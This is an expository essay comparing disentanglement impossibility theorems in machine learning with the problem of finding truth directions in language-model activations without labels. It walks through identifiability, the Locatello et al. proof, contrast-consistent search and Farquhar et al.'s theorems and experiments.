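# Disentanglement impossibility theorems and the search for what a neural network knows: where the analogy fails

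## The analogy and the terms needed to judge it

Disentanglement impossibility theorems are results in machine learning theory about data produced by a few independent hidden causes, such as images whose pixels depend on which object is in view and where it stands. The theorems show that no method can recover those causes from the data without labels or assumptions about the model and the data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved one of them in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google (2023) obtained a negative result on a different question, whether an outsider can find out what a language model knows by studying the numbers it computes internally. In the related-work section of their paper, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, they wrote that this result is "analogous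 to the finding that disentangled representations seemingly cannot be identified without supervision". They did not develop the comparison beyond that sentence.

The finding they cite has a theoretical part and an experimental part. Locatello and colleagues first prove that disentanglement without labels is "fundamentally impossible without inductive biases on both the models and the data". An inductive bias is whatever leads a method to one solution among those that fit the evidence equally well. They then trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image data sets. Random seeds and tuning settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers saw no way to pick out the good models without labels. The words "seemingly" and "without supervision" in the cited sentence come from their summary of this experiment. "Without supervision" is a stronger claim than the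 theorem supports, since the theorem leaves open disentanglement without labels given suitable inductive biases. The theorem is still the more interesting part to compare, because it also covers methods that nobody has tried yet.

### Latent factors and truth directions

A generative model describes how data are produced, usually in two steps. The model first samples the values of some hidden variables, *z*, from a distribution P(*z*), then samples an observation, *x*, from P(*x* | *z*). For example, a computer program might choose a horizontal position and a size at random, then draw a white square with that position and size on a black background. Position and size are the latent factors. The observer sees only the picture, which may consist of thousands of pixels.

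A representation is a function that turns the picture into a short list of numbers. Locatello and colleagues note that the field has no agreed formal definition of disentanglement, but they adopt the usual intuition that when one latent factor changes, only one coordinate of a disentangled representation changes. For the square, a list of its position and size is disentangled. A list whose entries are position plus size and position minus size contains the same information, because the original pair can be computed from it, but it is entangled because moving the square changes both entries.

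Research on what language models know starts from an already trained network. The network processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, feed the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." and record the activations at the closing full stop, where the network can use the whole sentence. Each sentence yields 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers.

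To read something from these numbers, researchers fit a linear probe, a device that Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The version that Poulis and colleagues use computes

p = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*)),

where *h* is the activation vector, *μ* is the average activation vector over the training sentences, *w* contains one weight per number, and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) squashes any sum into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a network had only two activations and the weights were 2 and −1. A sentence with centred activations (1, 0.5) gets a sum of 1.5 and a score of about 0.82, and one with (−1, 0) gets −2 and about 0.12. If the researcher fits the weights to sentences labelled true or false, so that true ones score high, then *w* is a truth direction. "The city of Paris is in France." should lie towards one end of it and "The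 city of Paris is in Japan." towards the other.

There is good evidence that such directions exist, at least for simple facts. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), concluded from probing and causal experiments that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of statements linearly. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether their probes had picked up telltale wording by predicting the labels from short word sequences alone, without access to the network. On most of the truth data sets, the predictions were close to chance. In one transfer test, from sentences about cities to negated sentences about Spanish–English translation, wording alone scored 0.50, while the published probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99 on two sizes of model. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), offer one explanation for these directions.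 True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a network that tracks the difference predicts the next words better. When they trained a one-layer toy network on text of this kind, it developed a linear separation of true from false.

A direction that separates true from false sentences in one data set may track something other than truth. When Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences about cities, the probes from layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on new affirmative sentences but got almost every negated one wrong, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." The probes tracked a feature that matches truth only in sentences without "not". A rival feature is a property other than truth that fits the same evidence equally well. The researchers could detect this rival feature because they also had negated sentences labelled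 true or false.

The analogy concerns the harder task of finding truth without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) took on this task in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* because language models can repeat human misconceptions and human labels become less reliable as questions get harder. They start from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?", complete each one with "Yes" and with "No", and record the activations for both halves of this contrast pair. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), then fits a linear probe that gives the two halves confident and opposite scores. Farquhar and colleagues answered that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet this condition as well as truth does, and that in practice CCS often finds one of these other features. The two groups also describe slightly different goals. Burns and colleagues set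 out to answer the questions correctly, whereas Farquhar and colleagues want to find the model's knowledge, by which they mean real-world information encoded in its weights. Both check their probes against reference answers, so on questions the model gets wrong, this check may not show whether a probe has found the model's knowledge.

### What it means for something to be identifiable

The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the term "identifiability" in 1949 to keep two difficulties apart: having too few observations, and facing a question that even infinitely many observations would leave open. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, give a definition loose enough to fit both latent factors and truth directions. It has three ingredients. The first is a set of candidates *S*, each a complete description of how things might be, and the assumptions determine which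 candidates belong to the set. The second is a function λ(*S*), which gives the evidence an observer would have if *S* were the case. The third, θ(*S*), gives the value of whatever the observer wants to learn. The target θ is identifiable if, for any two candidates *S* and *S*′,

λ(*S*) = λ(*S*′) implies θ(*S*) = θ(*S*′).

Put differently, no change to the target leaves all the evidence and all the assumptions intact.

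This requirement is too strict in practice, so researchers declare some changes harmless in advance. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) mentions the scale of a hidden signal. For example, it doesn't matter if a method recovers a sound recording at double the volume. θ(*S*) and θ(*S*′) may then differ, but only in harmless ways. How much this weakens the requirement depends on which changes are allowed. *ICE-BeeM* (2020), a paper on identifiable deep models, adds the sensible condition that the list of allowed changes must be narrow enough for the answer to mean something.

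If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, they could be 3 and 7, 4 and 6, or −90 and 100, so the first number is not identifiable, although the sum is. *A nonparametric approach to practical identifiability of nonlinear mixed effects models* (Cassidy, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) gives a biological example. Cells in a dish multiply at rate *a* and migrate in at rate *b*, so their number grows as *x*(*t*) = *x*₀e^((*a*+*b*)*t*). The growth curve determines *a* + *b* but not either rate separately. Rates of 0.9 and 0.2 produce the same curve as 0.4 and 0.7, however often the biologist counts the cells.

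A better algorithm would not help either, because identifiability, as Hyvärinen and colleagues stress, is a property of the model, not of the estimation method. They illustrate this with a simulated coin. A computer draws a hidden number from a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio *μ*/*σ*. After a billion tosses, an observer knows that ratio almost perfectly but still cannot tell a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 from a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20.

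Suppose we add the assumption that *a* and *b* vary from dish to dish, each following an exponential distribution with its own average. The two averages then become identifiable from enough dishes, even though the split within any single dish stays unknown. This result is from Lavielle and Aarons, and Cassidy and colleagues reproduce it in simulation. When the true averages were 1 and 0.1, five simulated dishes were too few to locate them, but the estimates improved markedly with 50 and 200.

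Even then, the data look the same if *a* and *b* swap names, so the biologist learns that one process runs at an average rate of 1 and the other at 0.1, but not which is which. This ambiguity matters to someone who wants to know how fast the cells reproduce, but not to someone who only wants the two values. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022) make the general point in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* that whether a remaining ambiguity matters depends on the task, and that a model is good enough for a task if every solution that fits the data gives the same answer.

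### The argument by analogy

Farquhar and colleagues do not spell out what would follow if their problem and the disentanglement problem were alike in every respect that matters. As an argument it would run:

1. Unlabelled data do not fix the latent factors that produced them.
2. Finding truth in a network's unlabelled activations is the same kind of problem as finding latent factors in unlabelled data.
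3. So nobody can find truth in unlabelled activations without supervision or an inductive bias that favours it.

Their paper does not depend on this argument, since it has its own theorems and experiments, but the argument would extend its conclusion to more methods. The paper's theorems concern the CCS scoring rule, and its experiments cover CCS and two standard techniques for finding structure in unlabelled data. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar problems, but they present this as speculation, based on the likelihood that capable models also represent what other people believe. If the second premise were true, the disentanglement theorem would replace that speculation with a proof.

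The conclusion also leaves success possible. The evidence is consistent with several answers, so something else must determine which one a method finds, and that may be the right one. Locatello and colleagues explicitly allow for this, arguing that real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit. Their later summary of the work, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that some models may naturally settle on the right factors. Farquhar and colleagues similarly concede that the feature a method favours could turn out to be knowledge, though they see no theoretical reason to count on it.

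The disentanglement theorem establishes roughly the first premise, for two or more statistically independent factors and with no restriction on how they produce the data. The analogy depends on the second premise, and the definition of identifiability shows that judging it requires comparing the two problems' targets, evidence and assumptions. Two problems can differ in any of these even if both involve hidden quantities and missing labels. Among the assumptions, the functions each problem allows should be compared separately, because a rival solution counts only if the allowed functions can express it. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove a version of this for generative models, where an ambiguity must be compatible with both the allowed functions and the allowed distributions of the latent variables.

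| | Disentanglement | Truth in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Target | All the latent factors, each in its own coordinate | One yes-or-no property: whether a statement is true, or whether the model's knowledge supports it |
| Evidence | Any number of unlabelled observations | Unlabelled activations of a fixed network, on inputs that the researcher chooses and pairs |
| Allowed functions | Arbitrary functions from factors to data | In the CCS theorems, any yes-or-no function of the questions; in actual use, a linear probe |
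| Changes that preserve the evidence | Mixing the factors into new ones with the same distribution, and adjusting the function that generates the data to match | Putting another yes-or-no feature in the place of truth, with an equally good CCS score |
| Differences counted as harmless | Usually the order and scale of the factors | During evaluation, which end of the direction means "true" |

The last entry on the truth side depends on having reference answers, which are available in testing. The CCS score is the same whichever end of the direction stands for "true", so Burns and colleagues use the reference answers to check both ways of labelling the probe's answers and report the more accurate one. They also sketch a way to tell which end is "true" without labels, using statements joined by "and".

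## What the disentanglement theorem proves

Theorem 1 of Locatello and colleagues is a statement about latent factors alone. It assumes that there are at least two of them and that their joint distribution has a density of the form

p(*z*) = p(*z*₁) · p(*z*₂) · … · p(*z*_d), with *d* > 1.

A density of this form is said to factorize, and it means that the factors are statistically independent, so that knowing the position of a square, for example, does not help anyone guess its size. For every such distribution there are infinitely many one-to-one functions *f*, from the set of possible factor values onto itself, with two properties:

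- *f*(*z*) has exactly the same distribution as *z*, that is, P(*z* ≤ *u*) = P(*f*(*z*) ≤ *u*) for every *u*.
- ∂*f*_i(*u*)/∂*u*_j ≠ 0 for all *i* and *j* and almost every *u*, so a small change in any one factor changes every coordinate of *f*(*z*).

Locatello and colleagues call *z* and *f*(*z*) "completely entangled" when the derivatives behave this way. Reordering or rescaling the factors would leave most of these derivatives at zero, so *f* is not a difference that researchers usually consider harmless.

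The theorem does not mention the data, so Locatello and colleagues derive the impossibility of disentanglement from it by adding an observer who sees only samples of *x*, not the factors or the process that turns them into data. The impossibility holds however many samples the observer sees. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* contrasts this with learning from labels, where even a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar known examples, reaches the right answer with unlimited data.

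### How the proof builds rival factors

Suppose the square's position and size are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Rotating the pair is the obvious way to mix them, but it changes their distribution. The possible pairs fill a unit square, which a 45-degree rotation turns into a diamond. At a tip of the diamond, one coordinate determines the other, so the new coordinates are not independent.

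Two independent Gaussian variables don't have this problem. Their joint density is (1/2π) e^(−(*y*₁² + *y*₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the centre and so looks the same from every angle. The proof therefore converts the factors to Gaussian variables, rotates those, and converts the result back:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, *F*_i(*z*_i), the share of values at or below it. Percentiles have a uniform distribution whatever the factor's own distribution was.
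2. Turn each percentile into the value at that percentile of a standard bell curve, using Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution function Φ.
3. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix *A* (a rotation or a reflection) that has no zero entries.
4. Convert each new value back to a percentile with Φ, and then to the scale of the original factor with *F*_i⁻¹.

Written as one formula,

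*f*_i(*u*) = *F*_i⁻¹( Φ( Σ_j *A*_ij Φ⁻¹(*F*_j(*u*_j)) ) ).

If the factors are uniform, *F*_i changes nothing, so only the Gaussian conversion and the rotation remain. A clockwise turn of 45 degrees takes (*y*₁, *y*₂) to ((*y*₁ + *y*₂)/√2, (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/√2). A square at position 0.9 with size 0.5 has Gaussian values 1.28 and 0. The rotation turns these into 0.91 and −0.91, which are at the 82nd and 18th percentiles. The table also includes a larger square at the same position and a square of the original size further to the left.

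| Position and size | Gaussian values | After the rotation | Rival factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, −0.91) | (0.82, 0.18) |
| (0.9, 0.7) | (1.28, 0.52) | (1.28, −0.54) | (0.90, 0.30) |
| (0.6, 0.5) | (0.25, 0) | (0.18, −0.18) | (0.57, 0.43) |

Enlarging the square from 0.5 to 0.7 without moving it raises both rival factors. Moving it from 0.9 to 0.6 without resizing it lowers one and raises the other.

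If the mixed numbers are still independent and uniform, both should exceed 0.5 a quarter of the time, which we can check by hand. Working backwards through the rotation, we find that both exceed 0.5 exactly when the size is greater than both the position and one minus the position. If we plot size against position in a unit square, these conditions pick out the top one of the four triangles formed by the diagonals, and its area is 1/4.

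The claim about derivatives follows from the chain rule. The derivative of *f*_i with respect to *u*_j equals *A*_ij times positive numbers from the conversions, so it is nonzero wherever *A*_ij is. A 90-degree turn fails because its matrix contains zeros and it only swaps the factors and reverses one of them. With two factors, every angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees works, which gives infinitely many alternatives. For any number of factors, Locatello and colleagues use the reflections *A* = *I* − 2*vv*ᵀ, where *v* is a vector of length 1 with first entry √α and all other entries √((1 − α)/(*d* − 1)). Each α between 0 and 0.5 yields a different matrix without zeros.

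### The decoder that compensates

The decoder is the function from factors to data. In the example, it is the program that draws a square from a position and a size. The rival model has different factors and a different decoder, which applies *f*⁻¹ to the rival factors to recover a position and a size, then draws the square as before. The rival decoder therefore draws the same picture from (0.82, 0.18) as the original decoder draws from (0.9, 0.5). Since the rival factors are also independent and uniform, the two models produce the same distribution of pictures.

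The argument also covers decoders that add noise. If the original model produces *x* from *z* with probability P(*x* | *z*), the rival produces *x* from *ẑ* with probability P(*x* | *f*⁻¹(*ẑ*)). Substituting *ẑ* = *f*(*z*) gives

∫ P(*x* | *f*⁻¹(*ẑ*)) p(*ẑ*) d*ẑ* = ∫ P(*x* | *z*) p(*z*) d*z*,

because *f* leaves the distribution of the factors unchanged. The right-hand side is the distribution of the data under the original model, and the left-hand side is the distribution under the rival.

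Under the definition of identifiability, a candidate is a distribution for the factors together with a decoder, the evidence is the distribution of *x*, and the target is the function that assigns factor values to a picture. The original and rival models produce the same evidence but have different targets. An unsupervised method receives the same data in both cases and has no basis for returning different representations, so any representation it returns is wrong for at least one of the two models. If it returns position and size, for example, it has disentangled the original factors but entangled the rival ones. Raising the second rival factor from 0.18 to 0.30 while holding the first at 0.82 moves the square from 0.90 to 0.84 and enlarges it from 0.50 to 0.61.

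This depends on the decoder being unknown. Someone who had the drawing program could work out which position and size produced a given picture, and the answer for the picture above would be (0.9, 0.5). Given (0.82, 0.18), the original program draws a much smaller square, slightly further left. The rival factors fit the picture only when combined with the rival program, and the pictures alone cannot rule that program out. An impossibility proof for truth by the same argument would therefore need some part of the problem that the researcher cannot see and that can change to compensate when a rival feature replaces truth.

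In neural networks the compensation can be very simple. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) discusses variational autoencoders, a family of networks that learn to generate data from latent variables. All six methods that Locatello and colleagues tested are based on them. These networks usually model the latent variables as Gaussian, so a rotation alone produces a rival, and the first layer of the decoder can cancel it. Training fits the distribution of the data, but this does not guarantee anything about the latent variables that the network has learned. Methods for disentanglement commonly reward the network for making its coordinates independent, but this does not help, because the rival factors are exactly as independent as the true ones.

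### The older result on nonlinear independent component analysis

The rotation problem is much older than neural networks. It arises in classical factor analysis, which models measurements as weighted sums of hidden Gaussian factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain the problem by counting knowns and unknowns. Variances and covariances completely determine the distribution of Gaussian data with mean zero. Two measurements therefore provide three known numbers, two variances and one covariance, but mixing two factors into two measurements involves four unknown weights, so the angle of rotation is undetermined. Independent component analysis (ICA) solves this for weighted sums by assuming that the hidden variables are independent and not Gaussian.

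Nonlinear ICA allows any smooth and invertible function in place of a weighted sum, and the assumption that made the linear case solvable is no longer enough. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998; full paper 1999) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the mixing function, and they showed how to construct families of them. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his work, Hyvärinen summarizes this as a proof that the solution is "highly non-unique if the data has no temporal structure". Hyvärinen and Pajunen also proposed an identifiable version that strongly restricts the nonlinearity.

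Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the underlying construction to Georges Darmois in 1952. Given two observed variables, he defined a new one,

*g*(ξ₁, ξ₂) = P(*x*₂ < ξ₂ | *x*₁ = ξ₁).

Let *x*₁ be a person's height and *x*₂ their weight. Then *g* is the person's weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height this percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is independent of height, although weight is not. Height and percentile together determine weight. They therefore qualify as two independent hidden variables that generated the data, even though height is one of the measurements.

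The example could start with body mass index instead of height, and the second variable would then be a percentile among people with the same index. With more variables, one takes each new variable's percentile given all the earlier ones. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that the order of the variables is arbitrary and that a different order gives a different solution. For images, this would mean that the brightness of any single pixel could pass for one of the independent causes, a conclusion that Khemakhem and colleagues call absurd. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes the remaining freedom another way. Once a method has found independent uniform components, any one-to-one, volume-preserving map of the unit cube onto itself turns them into another solution. The function *f* in the example of the square is one such map.

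Theorem 1 added less to the earlier mathematics than its reputation in machine learning might suggest. Locatello and colleagues cite the 1999 paper and call their own conclusion "perhaps unsurprisingly" negative. The main novelty they claim is the explicit construction of two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other. Darmois's construction doesn't provide this directly because it leaves its starting variable unchanged, so getting an entangled solution requires mixing the variables first. Hyvärinen and colleagues regard the theorem as "a slight variation" on Darmois. Khemakhem and colleagues present the same steps, which make the variables uniform, then Gaussian, rotate them and transform them back, and they describe the proof as well known.

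Working with the factors instead of the data still has a practical advantage. Basic nonlinear ICA assumes no noise and as many observed variables as hidden ones. Theorem 1 constructs its alternative factors from the original factors alone, so it applies equally when two factors produce thousands of noisy pixels. The theorem was also aimed at researchers who were proposing new unsupervised methods for the task it shows to be impossible in general.

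### What the theorem leaves open

The assumption that the factors are independent is probably the least important one. Locatello and colleagues say in a footnote that the theorem applies only to factorizing distributions but that they expect a similar result for others. They repeat this expectation in the extended version of the paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020). An argument by Khemakhem and colleagues largely supports it. Suppose larger squares tend to appear further to the right. Replacing each square's size with its percentile among squares at the same position makes the two variables independent. Making them Gaussian, rotating them, and converting them back then gives a pair with the same distribution as the original, including the correlation. This is enough to make the factors unidentifiable, though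 Khemakhem and colleagues do not check that every factor affects every new coordinate.

The theorem assumes that the factors have a density, which only continuous factors do, so it does not cover yes-or-no properties such as truth. The proof fails for these at the first step, because the percentiles of a variable with two values are not uniformly distributed.

The conclusion can also fail when the factors are yes-or-no. Suppose each picture shows a cat with probability 0.3 and otherwise a dog, and independently has a dark background with probability 0.6 and otherwise a light one. An observer who can tell the four kinds of picture apart finds dark cats in 18 per cent of them, light cats in 12, dark dogs in 42 and light dogs in 28. There are three ways to split the four kinds into two pairs: by animal, by background, or by a mixed property that dark cats and light dogs have and the other two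 kinds lack. The mixed property holds in 46 per cent of pictures. If it were independent of the animal, dark cats would make up 0.3 × 0.46, or about 14 per cent, and not 18. It is not independent of the background either. An observer who assumes two independent yes-or-no factors, each splitting the four kinds into pairs, can therefore conclude that they are animal and background, although not which is which. If both probabilities were 0.5, the mixed property would be independent of each of the others, and the observer could not tell which two of the three were the factors. So whether yes-or-no factors can be identified can depend on the exact probabilities, whereas for continuous factors Theorem 1 holds whatever the distributions are.

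The observer in the theorem also sees separate samples whose order carries no information. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that Darmois's construction relies on the same assumption. Suppose instead that the observer sees videos in which the square jumps to a new random position in every frame but keeps its size. Both rival factors depend on size, so the first rival factor in one frame helps to predict the second in the next, with a correlation of 0.5 on the Gaussian scale. Position and size don't predict each other across frames. An observer who assumes that the factors are independent of each other across frames, as well as within each frame, can therefore reject the rival pair.

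Labels or experiments would also separate the two models. If someone labels a few pictures with the size of the square, the observer can check which representation has a coordinate that follows the labels. If an experimenter can turn a single dial on the machine that makes the pictures, and the square moves without growing or shrinking, position is one of the machine's own factors. The theorem doesn't establish how many labels or experiments this would take. It also doesn't cover restricted decoders, since the rival decoder might not belong to the permitted class. For instance, if the true decoder is a weighted sum and the factors are uniform, the rival decoder in the example is not a weighted sum, and linear ICA can recover the factors.

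Finally, the theorem proves that rivals exist but does not give the probability that a method will find them. Every method fails on some source of data, but the structure of real data may still let it succeed in practice, as Locatello and colleagues concede. The inductive bias they call for requires a method that favours some solutions over others, and data from a process for which the favoured solutions are the true ones. For instance, a preference for simple drawing programs would presumably select position and size over their rivals, since the rival program does everything the original does and has to convert the numbers first. The same preference would select the wrong factors if the pictures came from a machine whose dials really did control the rival factors. Locatello and colleagues used experiments, including the 12,000 trained models, to find out how far existing methods benefit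 from such biases.

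## What has been proved and found about unsupervised search for truth

The disentanglement theorem does not cover yes-or-no properties, so an impossibility result for truth needs its own proof. Farquhar and colleagues gave one for the scoring rule that contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses to choose a probe. They then tested which features the method picks in practice.

### How contrast-consistent search works

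The answer to a clear yes-or-no question cannot be both "Yes" and "No". Burns and colleagues expected few features inside a language model to obey this rule as truth does, so they designed CCS to look for a direction in the activations that obeys it:

1. Write a contrast pair for each question *q*, with *x*⁺ ending in "Yes" and *x*⁻ in "No". Other opposites also work, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews.
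2. Record the activations at the end of each text, φ(*x*⁺) and φ(*x*⁻).
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. The results are φ̃(*x*⁺) and φ̃(*x*⁻).
4. Give each text a score between 0 and 1 with a linear probe, *p*(*x*) = σ(*w* · φ̃(*x*) + *b*).
5. Adjust *w* and *b* until the scores for the two halves of each pair are as consistent and confident as possible.
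6. Combine the two scores into one answer per question, and decide which end of the direction means "true".

The third step is necessary because the two halves of a pair differ in their last word, "Yes" or "No", as well as in whether they are true. A probe that detected only the last word would give confident and opposite scores to the two halves of every pair. Subtracting the averages removes the part of the last-word difference that is the same for all questions.

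The fifth step minimizes a loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from what the method asks for. For one question it is

*L* = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving every text 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the lower score towards 0. The second term is not enough alone either, because a probe could satisfy it by giving every text 0. Scores of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two scores of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

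CCS averages *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻) and answers "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. In this example, the average is 0.85. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used reference answers to decide. Bashkansky et al. (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, made this choice without labels by using conjunctions. This can work because a conjunction is true only if both of its parts are, so "true" should become the rarer answer when a researcher joins unrelated statements with "and".

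Burns and colleagues tested CCS with six models on 10 data sets that covered sentiment, topics, common sense and reading comprehension. Its accuracy averaged 71.2 per cent, against 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. They took a model's own answer to be the option to which it assigned the higher probability, after adjusting the threshold so that both options came up equally often. The averages omit T0, which had been trained on nine of the 10 data sets. Among the other five models, the difference ranged from a gain of almost 13 points for T5 to a loss of 2 points for RoBERTa. A linear probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent, so the activations contained a good deal of relevant information that CCS did not find.

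One test came closer to separating what a model knows from what it says. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real ones, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes from a single model. All of these results date from 2022 and come from models such as T5, with 11 billion parameters. They show that a probe fitted without labels could compete with the answers of models of that time, but not how it would compare with those of much stronger models.

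### Every labelling can get a perfect score

The first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues concerns any function *g* that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It states that the probe with

*p*(*x*⁺) = *g*(*q*) and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *g*(*q*)

has the lowest possible loss, zero, and that its answers are exactly *g*. The proof consists of putting these scores into the formulas:

- Consistency: [*g* − (1 − (1 − *g*))]² = [*g* − *g*]² = 0.
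- Confidence: min{*g*, 1 − *g*}² = 0, because *g* is either 0 or 1 and so one of the two numbers is 0.
- Final answer: ½[*g* + (1 − (1 − *g*))] = *g*.

The function *g* could equally well be the correct answer, whether the question contains an even number of letters, or the outcome of a coin toss for each question. Three questions have 2³ = 8 labellings and a thousand have 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and every labelling gets a perfect score. Deciding which end of the direction means "true" only chooses between a labelling and its exact opposite, so half of the labellings remain.

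Real probes are not perfect, and the function σ never quite reaches 0 or 1. The second theorem therefore starts from any probe *p*, however good or bad its loss, and any labelling *g*. It constructs a new probe with the same loss whose answers are *g*. Wherever *p* already gives the answer that *g* requires, the new probe copies its scores. Elsewhere it replaces both scores by one minus their value. Farquhar and colleagues write this as

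*p*′ = *p* ⊕ (*f* ⊕ *g*),

where *f* stands for the answers of the original probe and *a* ⊕ *b* = (1 − *a*)*b* + (1 − *b*)*a*. If *a* and *b* are both 0 or 1, this is "exclusive or", which equals 1 when they differ.

Flipping both scores leaves the consistency term alone, because the sum of the scores misses 1 by the same amount in the other direction. The confidence term needs a small correction first. In its original form it rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1, for no good reason, so Farquhar and colleagues replace it by

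min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻), 1 − *p*(*x*⁺), 1 − *p*(*x*⁻)}².

Flipping only reorders these four numbers, so the minimum stays the same. It also turns an average of 0.85 into 0.15, which reverses the answer, though an average of exactly 0.5 does not change.

For three questions whose correct answers are yes, no and yes, the first probe in the table outputs all three correctly. The second probe outputs "Yes" whenever the question begins with "Is".

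| Question | Scores of the truth probe for "Yes" and "No" | Its answer | Scores of the rival probe | Its answer | Loss of either probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0.9, 0.2 | Yes | 0.1, 0.8 | No | 0.02 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0.3, 0.8 | No | 0.7, 0.2 | Yes | 0.05 |
| Is Paris in France? | 0.8, 0.2 | Yes | 0.8, 0.2 | Yes | 0.04 |

Both probes have a total loss of 0.11, although the rival gets two of the three questions wrong. With the original confidence term, the truth probe would have a higher loss than the rival, 0.19 against 0.11, only because more of the rival's scores lie near 0.

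Farquhar and colleagues point out that their theorems prove only that such probes exist. Whether a linear probe can express them depends on the activations and the number of questions, and training may not find them. The probe that training finds depends on inductive biases, which may come from the wording of the prompt, the training procedure or the model. The theorems therefore refute one argument for CCS, that its loss singles out truth by design, but they don't prove that CCS fails.

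### Random words and other people's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5, and a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions. They compared CCS with two standard methods that ignore consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most, and *k*-means, as used here, sorts data into two clusters. They applied both methods to the difference between the activations of the two halves of each pair. They ran every method from 50 random starting points and reported all the results, whereas Burns and colleagues had run CCS 10 times and kept the probe with the lowest loss.

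In the first experiment, each question was whether a film review was positive or negative, and a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", followed the answer. Both halves of a pair got the same word. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without these words, but accuracy fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, when the words were added. PCA and *k*-means sorted the questions by the random word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100 per cent accuracy.

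To get a low loss, a probe has to combine the word with the answer, because a probe that detected only "Banana" would give both halves of a pair the same score. It could, for example, give high scores to "positive. Shed" and "negative. Banana" and low scores to the other two combinations. The first theorem describes this kind of probe, but it left open whether a weighted sum of Chinchilla's activations could express one. The experiment showed that it could.

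The effect was weaker on a data set about the topics of short texts. There, the correct answer stood out more than the random word in Chinchilla's activations, and PCA and *k*-means still found it, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. The fine-tuned T5 was also more resistant to the random word. With the original T5, all the unsupervised methods stayed near chance on the topic data set, although a probe trained with labels solved the task. So a method can miss truth even without a distraction if truth does not stand out enough in the activations.

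Real data are unlikely to have the word "banana" inserted at random, so the second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and each review came with her opinion that it was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this with Chinchilla and T5, but it took several with the fine-tuned T5. The probes may have found a representation of what Alice believes, but Farquhar and colleagues note that a feature for whether the word in her opinion matches the word in the answer would explain the results equally well.

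The third experiment avoids this problem because Alice does not give an opinion on the question itself. The prompt contains three worked examples about the topics of texts. Alice answers correctly except when the topic is a company, because she is an anti-capitalist and doesn't like to say "company". Half of the test texts were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answers for these texts and mostly correct answers for the others. The probes differed only in their random starting points, so CCS did not consistently find either the truth or the character's answers. PCA and *k*-means remained accurate on Chinchilla, and all the methods remained accurate on the fine-tuned T5. This experiment is the most relevant to the worry that a search could find simulated beliefs instead of a model's own knowledge, but the effect appeared clearly in only one method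 and one model.

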